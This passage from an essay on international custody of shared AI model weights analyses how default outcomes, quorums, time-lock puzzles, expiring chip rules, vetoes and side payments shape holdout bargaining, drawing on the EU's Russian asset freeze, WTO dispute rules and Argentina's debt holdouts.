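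If the fallback is $80 million, the voter will accept anything up to $120 million, which is equally far from the voter's ideal of $100 million. With a fallback of $50 million, the board can get $150 million. If a rejection would leave the schools with no money, the board can get $200 million. The board gets more as the fallback gets worse, even though the voter's wishes stay the same. Romer and Rosenthal later found evidence of this in Oregon, where school districts with very low fallback budgets tended to spend more.

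A holdout can use a bad default in the same way. Suppose unlocking a new version of the model is worth $90 million to Canada, and the last key-holder neither gains nor loses from it. If they reach a deal, the two states split Canada's gain over the default equally.

| Default outcome | Canada's value without a deal | Gain from a deal | Holdout's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay locked | $0 | $90 million | $45 million |
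| Canada's existing access continues | $70 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Unlocking proceeds unless four of nine states object | $90 million | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, Canada can keep using an older version that it already has permission to run, so the holdout can demand concessions only for the improvement over that version. In the third row, a lone objector has no bargaining power because the unlocking will go ahead anyway.

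The third default doesn't eliminate holdouts. If three states have genuine objections, a fourth can block the unlocking by objecting too. Canada would then pay that state up to half of $90 million to stay quiet, just as it would pay for a missing share. Unlike an ordinary 6-of-9 rule, this default counts silence as consent.

The default also affects the key-holder. Suppose that if the talks fail, the key-holder loses its own access to the model, which is worth $30 million to it, and Canada gets nothing. An equal split then gives each state a gain of $60 million, so Canada pays $30 million instead of $45 million. A key-holder with an equally good model of its own would lose nothing and could still charge $45 million. A default that shuts everyone out therefore limits the price less when the key-holder depends less on the project.

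### Chip rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie face the same choice of default in their scheme for AI chips that enforce international rules. The chips would accept new rules only if the required states had signed them.

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules.
2. Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months, which a clock on the chip measures.
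3. If the lifetime runs out before the owner installs another update, the chip locks down.
4. A set fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current update if the whole group can't agree on a new one.

Each version's expiry date forces every state to adopt the latest rules. Without it, one state could quietly delay installing a stricter update until the others had installed theirs, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules forbid. The first versions might last only a month so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer.

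The fourth step prevents one approver from holding the others hostage. If the chips needed unanimous approval to keep running, any approver could threaten every three months to shut them all down, and Aarne and Petrie warn that it could extract excessive concessions. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules, because it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign and keep using its own.

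Letting a single approver extend an update is also dangerous. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules after discovering a new risk. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres, and the chips there would have no way to detect that stricter rules exist.

Requiring more signatures makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier. For a group of three approvers, the numbers are as follows.

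| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to extend secretly | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The number of approvers needed to pass a decision and the number needed to block it always add up to one more than the total number of approvers, so in a group of fixed size, raising one lowers the other. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can pass or block a decision and use that power to extract concessions from the third. With nine approvers, it takes five to do either. A larger group is therefore safer against both dangers, but it makes it harder to change the rules unanimously.

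Aarne and Petrie also suggest technical checks. Chips could report which update they are running, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Each approver's signing key could be kept in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the device's details to further research.

A baseline set of rules would let a chip with an expired update continue small-scale computing and perhaps some approved uses, instead of locking down completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later update could remove these uses. If the baseline covered most uses apart from AI research, the scheme might not need extensions. But writing such rules into early chips would be very difficult, and major states would probably not accept an indefinite halt to their most advanced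 research.

There is also a case for keeping the veto over extensions. If AI development could endanger everyone, it may be reasonable to let it continue only while every major state agrees. Some people might welcome a group's power to block extensions, since the group could use it to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of benefits. Whether this counts as ransom or legitimate bargaining depends a good deal on what the group asks for.

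Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners would then have no reason to fear future updates, and nobody would need to force them to install any. This might suit states that had recently banned nearly all large computations after a serious AI accident and then allowed them again one by one. A ratchet works badly if the states discover a new danger later, because they can't tighten the rules or make owners repair a security flaw.

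A custody scheme could adopt the extension rule for sessions already running. Canada's permission to examine power-grid software might expire after three months, but five of the nine states could extend it on the same terms. Canada would still need approval from six states for a new purpose or a more powerful version of the model. A holdout could then demand concessions for approving the expansion without threatening the work already under way.

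### Thirty-day limits in a draft treaty

An expiring decision can have the opposite effect if older, looser rules return when it lapses. This could happen under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. The treaty would halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it by consensus.

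If the Council can't agree on a change, the existing rule stays in force. Waiting for agreement could take too long in an emergency, so the head of the treaty's technical body, the Director-General, could immediately change the limits on computing used for training, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes would last thirty days. Keeping them longer would require the Council's approval, which either of its founding members could veto.

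Suppose the Director-General halves the training limit because researchers have found a much more efficient way to train dangerous models. The United States approves, but China wants a concession on another matter. China only has to wait thirty days for the old limit to return. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, by contrast, a failure to agree would eventually shut the chips down unless enough approvers extended the old rules.

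A fixed limit also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given amount of computing to become more capable as methods improve, despite the treaty's restrictions on research. If training became twice as efficient every year, a limit left unchanged for three years would allow models that would have needed eight times as much computing when it was set. A state that prefers looser rules could get them just by blocking every revision.

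The treaty could instead keep emergency limits in force until both Council members voted to remove them. That would take away the reward for waiting, but it would let a single official keep the limits in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues justify their slower review partly on the grounds that overzealous officials could impose restrictions with little benefit. As a compromise, either member could demand one extension, perhaps of 90 days, while independent researchers examined the evidence.

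Other parts of the draft use different defaults. Training runs above a certain size need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can stop one by doing nothing. Sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. If the technical body can't verify how a group of chips is being used, the owner must switch them off.

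A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and the equipment for making more. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger alternative, in which chips would need continuing approval from several members to operate. This would discourage withdrawal but also create the repeated vetoes that Aarne and Petrie worry about.

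### Frozen Russian assets

In December 2025, the EU made its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets continue by default. It had imposed the freeze in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and until the change all 27 member states had to agree to renew it every six months. If one refused, the freeze would lapse and Russia could recover the money. The assets were worth about €210 billion, and most were held at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium.

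Hungary could use each renewal to seek concessions. In January 2025, it held up the renewal of the economic sanctions, which included the freeze, until the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. The default also gave Russia an opportunity, since it needed to win over only one of the 27 governments to block a renewal.

On 12 December 2025, only nine days after the proposal, the EU adopted a regulation that keeps the assets frozen without renewal. It relied on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a qualified majority to adopt emergency economic measures. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, calls this a "bold legal workaround".

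| | Before 12 December 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| To continue the freeze | All 27 states must agree every six months | No further vote |
| To end it | One state refuses to renew | A Commission proposal and a qualified majority |
| What one government can obtain by refusing | Release of the assets | Nothing |

The regulation sets three conditions for releasing the assets. Russia must end the war, pay reparations to Ukraine, and stop posing a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must carry out its first annual review by 31 December 2026.

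After the change, Hungary could no longer gain leverage by threatening to release Russia's frozen money, but it kept its other vetoes. Kreilinger warned that Hungary might retaliate by blocking anything that still needed unanimity. Two months later, Hungary used another veto to block the guarantee for the EU's loan to Ukraine. It gave the damaged oil pipeline as its reason, so the block doesn't confirm Kreilinger's prediction.

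The main legal objection is that the freeze is a foreign-policy sanction, which requires unanimity under the treaties, and that Article 122 is meant for economic crises. The Council presented the freeze as a response to the economic damage Russia was causing in the EU. Viktor Orbán called the decision unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision shouldn't become a precedent for avoiding unanimity elsewhere.

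Article 122 also leaves out the European Parliament, which normally makes laws jointly with the member states. In August 2025 Parliament asked the EU's top court to annul an earlier defence-loan programme based on the same article, although it supported the programme. Kreilinger thinks that if a court ruled that the freeze had the wrong legal basis, it would probably leave the freeze's effects in place. The EU caused resentment in 2015 when it outvoted four Central and Eastern European countries on the relocation of refugees, and Kreilinger expects the resentment over the frozen assets could be worse.

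The EU could change the default without Hungary's consent only because its treaties already included a procedure for deciding by majority. The founders of a custody scheme would have to build a similar procedure into the hardware from the start.

### WTO rulings that take effect automatically

WTO members agreed to change their default for dispute rulings. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the WTO, a ruling on a trade dispute took effect only if members adopted it by consensus, so the losing country could block it. Most losing governments eventually let rulings through, but they could refuse in the disputes that mattered most to them.

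Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has adopted panel rulings by default. Members must adopt a ruling within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. Rejection therefore needs the winner's consent, which helps explain why members have never rejected a ruling this way.

The disputes over the European Community's banana imports show the difference. The Community's rules favoured bananas from former European colonies. GATT panels ruled against European banana policies in 1993 and 1994, but the Community blocked both rulings. Ecuador, the United States and three other countries then brought a case under the new system and won. The Community could no longer veto the ruling, so it took effect in September 1997.

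The European Community still didn't comply fully. The United States imposed trade sanctions on European goods in 1999, and the parties reached a final settlement only in 2009. The new default had made the ruling binding and allowed the winner to retaliate, but it couldn't make the Community change its policy. Under GATT, members had authorised retaliation only once in more than four decades, whereas they now authorise it by reverse consensus as well.

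Governments accepted the change as part of the package that created the WTO. The United States wanted rulings that other countries couldn't block, and other countries wanted the United States to stop imposing trade sanctions on its own authority. Each government also expected to win some disputes and lose others. Key-holders might accept a similar bargain before they know which of them will make the most requests or object most strongly.

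Critics objected that countries would lose control over obligations their legislatures had never approved. In 1994 Senator Bob Dole proposed a commission of judges to review WTO rulings against the United States. If the commission found three rulings improper within five years, Congress could start the process of leaving the organisation. Congress never set up the commission, but the United States later gave the complaint that WTO judges exceed their powers as its official reason for blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body.

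That blockage gave losing countries their veto back, because an appeal stops the default's 60-day clock until judges decide it. A custody agreement could have the same flaw if a key-holder could suspend a deadline by asking for a security review and then refuse to appoint the reviewers. The agreement would also need a time limit for the review and a default outcome if nobody completes it.

### Who gains by waiting

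Every default favours somebody, and the states it favours have less reason to compromise.

| Default outcome | Who can gain by refusing to agree |
|---|---|
| The weights stay locked | Holdouts, and states that want nobody to use the model |
| Existing access and rules continue | States that oppose tighter rules |
| The weights are released | States that want more use than the quorum would approve |

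In the earlier example, continuation reduced the holdout's price from $45 million to $10 million. But suppose Canada's engineers discover that the model can help users attack power grids as well as protect them. The other states want to limit the model's use, but the agreement says that existing access continues unless six states approve a change. Canada and three partners can now block the limit. They may ask for payment to accept it, although Canada was the requester when the project began.

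Release by default has a more serious drawback, because it is irreversible. Suppose the key becomes available after a year unless the states agree on something else, and three of the nine want unrestricted access. Those three couldn't have reached a quorum of six, but with release as the default, they can refuse every compromise, including the safeguards the other six want, and wait for the year to end.

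Treating silence as consent also removes some protection against mistakes. Suppose a request to unlock the weights is dangerous, and each of nine states has a 50% chance of noticing the danger and objecting in time. If it takes four objections to block the request, it goes ahead about 25% of the time. If the states that miss the danger don't answer, a rule that requires six active consents blocks it every time. That rule would also block many harmless requests, as the example of overworked ministries showed.

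States could choose a different default for each kind of decision. They could continue routine access for a limited period, keep the weights locked for new and dangerous uses, and let urgent safety limits take effect while they negotiate. Disputes would then shift to which category a request belonged in. If Canada called its new version a routine update and a holdout called it a new use, someone would need authority to decide.

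### Time-locked keys

A written default can't produce a missing key share, any more than a tribunal's ruling could. If the weights are to be unlocked on a set date with only five states willing, the project has to arrange in advance a replacement for the sixth share.

A custody agreement could use a time-lock puzzle to set a deadline. *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner, 1996) proposed hiding a secret behind a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed it up much.

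A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. To hide a share whose value is 5, the project adds the final 16 and publishes 21. Anyone who completes the ten steps can subtract 16 to recover the share.

The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. Squaring 2 ten times produces 2 to the power of 1,024. The factors reveal that the remainders of powers of 2, when divided by 77, repeat every 60 steps, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The answer is therefore 2 to the power of 4, or 16. A real puzzle uses trillions of squarings and a number so large that nobody is known to be able to factor it with ordinary computers. Its creator must destroy the factors, or they could use them to open the puzzle early.

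A custody project could lock one additional share in a puzzle that takes about three months to solve. Under a 6-of-9 scheme, this share would be a tenth point on the same curve. The requester needs six states until the puzzle is solved and five afterwards, because anyone can then have the tenth share. Suppose five states are willing now, and waiting three months would reduce the value of unlocking from $90 million to $60 million. The last key-holder can then charge Canada $15 million instead of $45 million, because Canada would get $60 million by waiting.

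The same puzzle weakens the quorum for every request the share covers. Five states that wanted to use the model dangerously could also wait for the tenth share. Releasing more shares later would further reduce the number of states required. The project could limit this by giving each version of the model a separate key and time-locking a share only for low-risk versions.

Time-lock puzzles are also an unreliable way to set a deadline. In 1999 Rivest published one that needed about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to take around 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. A separate team using specialised hardware needed about two months. A state with faster chips than the designers expected could open a time-locked share long before the others.

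The project can't withdraw a puzzle after handing it out. If the states discover in the second month that the model is dangerous, the tenth share will still become available in the third. They could destroy the encrypted weights, but only if they trusted every member to destroy its copy.

An independent network can provide more accurate timing. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, publishes a new cryptographic signature every few seconds, and people can encrypt a message so that a particular future signature will decrypt it. The members also use a threshold scheme, so no single member can produce a signature early. But the scheme lets enough members block a signature by refusing to take part, so a custody project that relied on the network would replace one group that could block decryption with another.

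Secure hardware is the most flexible option. It could hold a share from each state and release the key on a set date unless four of them sent signed objections. It could also end a session after three months unless five extended it. A time-lock puzzle can't do either, because it opens regardless of objections and a copied key keeps working. But the hardware needs a clock that its host can't slow down or reset, and it must receive the objections. A host that wanted the weights released could block objections by cutting the network cable on the last day. To prevent this, the hardware could require a fresh message from each state confirming that it had no objection, but then any state could again block the release by staying silent.

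## Removing the reward while keeping the right to refuse

Surplus shares and default outcomes help a requester get past a holdout, but they also help it get past a state that refuses because it thinks unlocking the weights would be dangerous. The states may have split the key precisely to prevent dangerous uses. Forethought's proposal, for instance, is meant to let the other members stop an American takeover. It would be better if a state could still refuse but couldn't profit from refusing.

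### The case for a veto

Aarne and Petrie argue for accepting a veto because AI development could endanger everyone. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they suggest limiting the damage from a refusal by separating the chips used for AI research from those that run finished systems. The veto would cover research, and the other chips would follow the baseline rules. A hospital could then keep using its AI system while governments argued about the next model.

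Aarne and Petrie also discuss vetoes meant for bargaining, which they don't expect states to use often. Each bloc could have the power to disable much of the others' AI computing, or only to block new kinds of training runs. This power is meant to let states that have fallen behind press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A state that did this would be asking for something in return for its consent, as a holdout does, but the founders would have intended it. A custody agreement should therefore specify whether the key shares are meant as bargaining power or only as a safeguard.

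The main argument against such vetoes is the hostage problem that Aarne and Petrie raise about chip updates. A veto also gives control to the state with the most extreme view. If every state must approve new safety rules, the state most tolerant of risk decides how strict they are, and if every state must approve unlocking the weights, the most cautious state decides whether it happens.

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) defend vetoes for institutions such as universities and research funders. They argue that these institutions produce many ethics statements about military AI but give nobody the authority to stop a harmful use. Their veto would apply to the transfer and deployment of AI, but not to research or publication. It would need a trigger defined in advance, such as a credible military use, and those affected could appeal. In their toy model, six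 organisations in a chain enforce only 13% of their responsibility without a veto and 100% with one. The 100% is an assumption, so the model provides little evidence of how well a veto would work. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture the body that holds the veto.

### Honest states can refuse too often

A veto can block good requests even if nobody wants payment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies well-meaning actors who can each start a project alone. The most optimistic actor decides whether the project starts, so bad projects go ahead too often. The same reasoning applies when each actor can block a project, except that the most pessimistic one decides.

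Suppose unlocking the weights would bring the nine states a combined net benefit of $10 million. Each state estimates this benefit independently, with a random error that has a standard deviation of $10 million, so each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that unlocking would do harm. The table also shows the opposite case, in which unlocking would do $10 million of harm and each state has a 16% chance of missing it.

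| Quorum | Good request blocked | Bad request approved |
|---|---|---|
| 9-of-9 | 79% | 1 in 16 million |
| 6-of-9 | 4% | 1 in 1,200 |

The states could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this takes time and may spread dangerous information, and that people often still disagree afterwards.

A state can also correct for having a veto without talking to anyone. If its veto matters only when everyone else is in favour, the others' willingness is evidence that it is too pessimistic. Armstrong (2016) says that actors who can each block a project should raise their estimates of its benefit. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, where any of four actors can start a project, each should do so only if it estimates the project's value at more than one standard deviation above zero. By symmetry, each of four states with vetoes should refuse only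 if its estimate is more than one standard deviation below zero.

This advice assumes that the other states are honest and reached their opinions independently. If all eight relied on the same faulty safety test, the objector might be the only one to have noticed the fault. A requester could also misuse the argument to wear down a state that had good reason to worry.

### Can anyone tell a ransom from a sincere refusal?

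Three signs suggest that a state is holding out for payment, though each has an innocent explanation.

- **It makes an unrelated demand.** A key-holder that wants help in a trade dispute before it lets Canada examine power-grid software is probably bargaining. But a state that expects real harm may also want compensation, and help with trade may be the most useful kind Canada can offer.
- **It reverses its position.** Hungary agreed to the EU's loan to Ukraine and blocked it two months later over an oil pipeline. A key-holder might also change its mind because engineers had found a new danger in the model.
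- **It refuses an independent safety review.** If a state says the model is unsafe, it should normally welcome a test. However, it may have learned of the danger from a spy whom a review would expose.

A strategic state can avoid all three signs. It can raise a plausible safety concern from the start, accept a review, and then ask for a longer one. It never has to name a price, because Canada will eventually ask what would help. The concern may even be genuine, but too small for the state to have refused without the hope of payment.

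Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. The veto may have reflected an honest judgment about the common good, a wish to defend an ally, or both.

The EU has no formal test for telling the two apart. Kiorri and Yilmaz point out in *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes* that governments present every veto as a matter of sovereignty.

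A penalty based on these signs could easily hit the wrong states. Suppose 20 of every 100 refusals come from holdouts, and 60% of holdouts make an unrelated demand, compared with 10% of honest objectors. Penalising such demands would then hit 12 holdouts and eight honest objectors. Once the penalty is in place, holdouts learn to hide their demands. If only 10% of them still make one, the penalty hits two holdouts and the same eight honest objectors.

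The signs may be good enough for deciding whom to question, but they are a poor basis for taking away a state's share or money. Rules that make holding out less profitable for everyone depend less on judging a government's motives.

### Fixing the shares in advance

A custody agreement could fix what each key-holder receives when the model runs. Suppose Canada would gain $80 million, of which the last key-holder is entitled to $8 million on unlocking. The payment gives the key-holder a reason to consent, but doesn't stop it from asking for more. If it and Canada split the gain equally, ignoring what the other states receive, it still gets $40 million, which is the $8 million plus an extra $32 million. An agreement with fixed shares therefore also needs a rule that makes the extra payment impossible or unattractive.

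Kominers and Weyl propose a five-step procedure, which they call Concordance, for cases such as land sales where a buyer needs every owner's plot.

1. The organisers fix each owner's share of any payment.
2. The buyer makes one offer for everything.
3. Each owner reports the lowest amount it would accept for its part.
4. If the offer covers the total of these amounts, the sale goes ahead and each owner gets its fixed share of the offer. Otherwise, there is no sale.
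5. An owner whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the estimated cost to the other owners.

In their example, a buyer offers $1,000 for land that two people, Ann and Bob, own in equal shares. Ann values her part at $100 and Bob values his at $950. If both report honestly, the total is $1,050, which is more than the offer, so there is no sale. Ann would like to sell, because she would get $500 for her part. If she reports zero, the total drops to $950 and the sale goes ahead. But Bob then gets $500 for land worth $950 to him, so Ann must pay a tax of $450. That leaves her with $50, which is less than the $100 her part is worth to her.

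Bob also pays a tax of $400, because his honest report prevents a sale that would have earned Ann that amount. Paying the tax is still better for him than selling at a loss of $450.

Suppose a requester offers nine key-holders $10 million each, $90 million in total, and consenting would cost eight of them $5 million each. The table shows what happens to the ninth.

| Ninth state's true cost | Cost it reports | Outcome | Its net result |
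|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Weights unlocked | Gains $10 million |
| Zero | $60 million | Blocked, with a $40 million tax | Loses $40 million |
| $60 million | $60 million | Blocked, with a $40 million tax | Loses $40 million instead of $50 million |
| $45 million | $45 million | Weights unlocked | Loses $35 million |

A state no longer profits from a false objection. But an honest state that would suffer a $60 million harm has to pay $40 million to prevent it, and if the harm would be $45 million, the others override its objection. Kominers and Weyl accept this. In a 2011 version of their paper, they guarantee each owner at least the best estimate of its loss based on other people's information. That estimate may be too low for a state with an unusual reason to be afraid, because others may not know about it.

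Concordance is also weak against collusion. If two of the nine states each falsely report a cost of $60 million, the request fails, and it would still fail if either report were left out. Neither state changes the outcome alone, so neither pays any tax.

A split key adds a difficulty, because overriding a state still requires that state's share. The key-holders would have to place their shares in shared hardware beforehand and let it apply the formula, giving up their veto in return for a right to compensation. As explained earlier, fully voluntary schemes break down as the number of owners grows, but Kominers and Weyl warn in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements* (2012) that forced sales can be wasteful and unfair. A custody agreement can reduce the reward for holding out and keep some right to refuse, but it probably can't preserve a full veto and also prevent all holdouts.

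### What Argentina promised its other creditors

Another approach is to require equal treatment. If Canada pays one key-holder for its consent, it must pay every other consenting state the same amount. Argentina's restructured bonds contained a similar clause.

Argentina defaulted in 2001 and in 2005 offered its creditors new bonds worth much less. Cruces and Samples (2016), in *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"*, put the loss at 73%, about twice the average for such restructurings. The new bonds included a rights upon future offers (RUFO) clause. Argentina interpreted this clause as entitling creditors who had accepted the bonds to any better deal that the holdouts received, according to Quartz's *Argentina’s last excuse for a standoff with bondholders ends at midnight*.

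Bonds worth $18.6 billion stayed out of the 2005 exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Argentina’s Defaulted Sovereign Debt*. After a second offer in 2010, about $6 billion remained, or 7% of the total. If the clause had applied to the other 93%, every extra dollar for the holdouts would have cost Argentina about $14. This gave the government a strong reason not to pay. It may also have persuaded some creditors to give up, though it's hard to separate the clause's effect from that of the second offer.

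The remaining holdouts went to court. A US court ordered Argentina to pay all its creditors or none. In 2014 Argentina paid none and defaulted again. The government said it couldn't improve its offer to the holdouts because of the clause, which was due to expire on 31 December 2014.

The standoff continued after the clause expired, so the clause was evidently not Argentina's only reason for refusing to negotiate. In *Statement Of Daniel A. Pollack, Special Master In Argentina Debt Litigation*, Pollack (2015), who was running the settlement talks for the court, reports passing on an invitation to negotiate from the hedge fund NML and other holdouts. The invitation had no preconditions and raised the possibility of a settlement without any immediate cash, but Argentina had not replied by 19 February. *RUFO expiration will not end Argentina debt lawsuits* (2015) had predicted in January that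 the government would leave the dispute to its successor, since an election was due in October.

The next government settled with the main holdouts in 2016. *How Hedge Funds Held Argentina for Ransom* called this excellent news for a few well-connected investors and terrible news for countries that face debt crises in the future. Cruces and Samples calculated that investors in the seven bonds with the highest holdout rates would have multiplied their money by eight on average with court judgments in 2008, and by 13 with judgments in 2015. These figures are based on the value of the legal claims, and a settlement may pay less. The last cases took another decade. In July 2026, *Duane Morris and Quinn Emanuel Secure Settlements for Holdouts* (Guthrie 2026) reported a payment of $67 million on a claim of more than $94 million.

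An equal-treatment clause would reduce a key-holder's reward but might not save the requester anything. Suppose Canada needs five consents under the 6-of-9 quorum and has four. Under the clause, paying the fifth state p costs Canada 5p. The product of the two states' gains is p × (80 − 5p), in millions of dollars, which is largest at p = 8. The last key-holder gets $8 million instead of the $40 million it would get without the clause, so it has less reason to hold out. But Canada still pays $40 million in total, and the four states that consented freely each receive $8 million because of the holdout's demand, so they may not press the holdout very hard to give way.

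The Argentine case also suggests that an equal-treatment clause shouldn't expire while the dispute is still worth winning. The holdout creditors could wait ten years for Argentina's clause to lapse because their claims kept earning interest. A key-holder has less time because the model loses value as open-weight models catch up, so even a two-year clause might outlast most of the reward.

### Deposits and reasons

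The agreement could also make refusal costly by requiring every key-holder to deposit $20 million, which it would lose if its refusal blocked a request. The last key-holder would then have something to lose if the talks failed, which would reduce the equal-split price from $40 million to $30 million. If Canada received the forfeited deposit, the price would drop to $20 million, because failure would also hurt Canada less. But Canada could then make money by requesting things that others were sure to refuse, so the deposit should go elsewhere.

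This rule would deter honest objectors. A state that expected $15 million of harm from unlocking would consent, because refusing would cost it $20 million. The deposit would also put more pressure on a small country than on a large one.

A gentler rule would take the deposit only from a state that refused without a good explanation, but someone would have to judge the explanations. Suppose an independent panel rejects half of the false ones and 10% of the honest ones. With a $20 million deposit, a false refusal costs $10 million on average and an honest one $2 million. The holdout's price falls only from $40 million to $35 million. Reducing it to zero would take a $160 million deposit. An honest refusal would then cost $16 million on average, so states that expected less harm than that would not refuse.

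Kominers and Weyl describe a version of Concordance that resembles a deposit. Each owner puts down money for or against the sale, the side with more money wins, and the organisers redistribute the money among the owners. Kominers and Weyl don't know how owners would behave under this rule. It is also flawed for a dangerous AI model, because a rich state's mild preference could outweigh a poor state's serious fear.

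Requiring states to explain a refusal, with no money at stake, is much safer for honest states. A refusing key-holder would have to say what harm it expected, what evidence it had, and what change to the request would satisfy it. If the key-holder feared a leak, Canada could offer a shorter session or more inspectors. The other members would notice if the key-holder then raised a new objection each time Canada met the last one.

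Publishing the reasons for an objection can be dangerous. A state might object because it found that the model could help someone design a pathogen, and a detailed explanation could teach others how. The state could instead explain its objection privately to a few inspectors with security clearance.

A duty to give reasons for refusing wouldn't stop a determined holdout. The United States has given detailed reasons for blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which still has no judges. But the duty would prevent a key-holder from stalling without explanation, and the states could share their evidence before any veto became final.

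### Favours nobody sees

All these rules are easier to apply to money than to favours. If the agreement forbids payment, Canada can still support the key-holder in a trade dispute or vote for its candidate to lead an international organisation, and it can wait a year before doing so. Even after a court case and years of press attention, outsiders can't say for certain whether the EU released funds to Hungary in return for its cooperation on Ukraine.

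A ban on payments could still reduce the incentive to hold out, because favours are often worth less to the recipient than they cost the giver. At the earlier rate of 40 cents on the dollar, the holdout would receive favours worth $16 million to it instead of $40 million.

Hidden favours defeat fixed shares and equal treatment almost completely, because the other states can't demand a matching payment they don't know about. Under Concordance, two states could secretly agree to exaggerate their costs on each other's behalf. A deposit is harder to evade because the state loses it in public, although Canada could secretly reimburse it.

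The duty to give reasons can help here if it also applies when a state changes its mind. Suppose a key-holder says for three months that a session would be unsafe and then consents, although nothing about the session has changed. The others still wouldn't know what it had received, but they would have good grounds to ask. The project could also require the requester and the last key-holder to disclose any agreements made between them during the talks. Close allies make many agreements, so most of those disclosed would be innocent.

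The reward may also come from a government outside the project. Human Rights Watch says China has long relied on its investments in Central and Eastern Europe to discourage tough EU action on Chinese human rights abuses. Similarly, a rival power could pay a key-holder to keep the weights locked. The custody agreement's disclosure rules wouldn't bind the rival, because it hasn't signed the agreement.

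### Where a strong veto makes sense

The states can use different rules for different decisions. A veto is most useful where a mistaken consent could not be undone and a mistaken refusal would do little harm.

| Action | If consent was a mistake | If refusal was a mistake | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weights or the key | Nobody can recall them | The states can release them later | All nine must agree |
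| Using the model for a new purpose | The states can end the session, but may be too late to prevent harm | The work starts late | Six of nine must agree |
| Continuing agreed access | The states can still stop it | Work in progress stops | Five of nine can extend it |

A 9-of-9 rule would be worthwhile only if a mistaken approval did about 860 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal, assuming the error rates in the earlier table and that good and bad requests are equally common. That ratio is quite plausible for releasing a model that could help design weapons, but hard to believe for a month of work on power-grid software.

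A state with a strong veto over release may also be able to charge little for its consent if the other states can already use the model. Belfield describes two ways to share a jointly trained model. Users could reach it through a secure system, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each participating country, which might make the model faster to use. Suppose a transfer would be worth $80 million to Canada and continued secure access $70 million. A state that could veto only the transfer could charge Canada at most about $5 million, half of the $10 million the transfer would add, because Canada could keep the access it already had. If the same state could also veto that access, it could charge $40 million.

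The stricter rule for release needs hardware to enforce it. If six states can unlock the weights for a session and hold their key shares directly, they can also rebuild the key elsewhere and release the weights without asking the other three. The project would have to keep the shares in devices that use them in approved sessions but never reveal them.

Safety measures shouldn't be subject to the same veto. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and makes proactive decisions by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the same rule in a custody scheme, a state suspected of copying the weights could block an inspection too. A small number of states should be able to order an inspection or pause a session for a few days. Extending the pause would require more states to agree,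 so that no key-holder could use it as a new way to demand payment.
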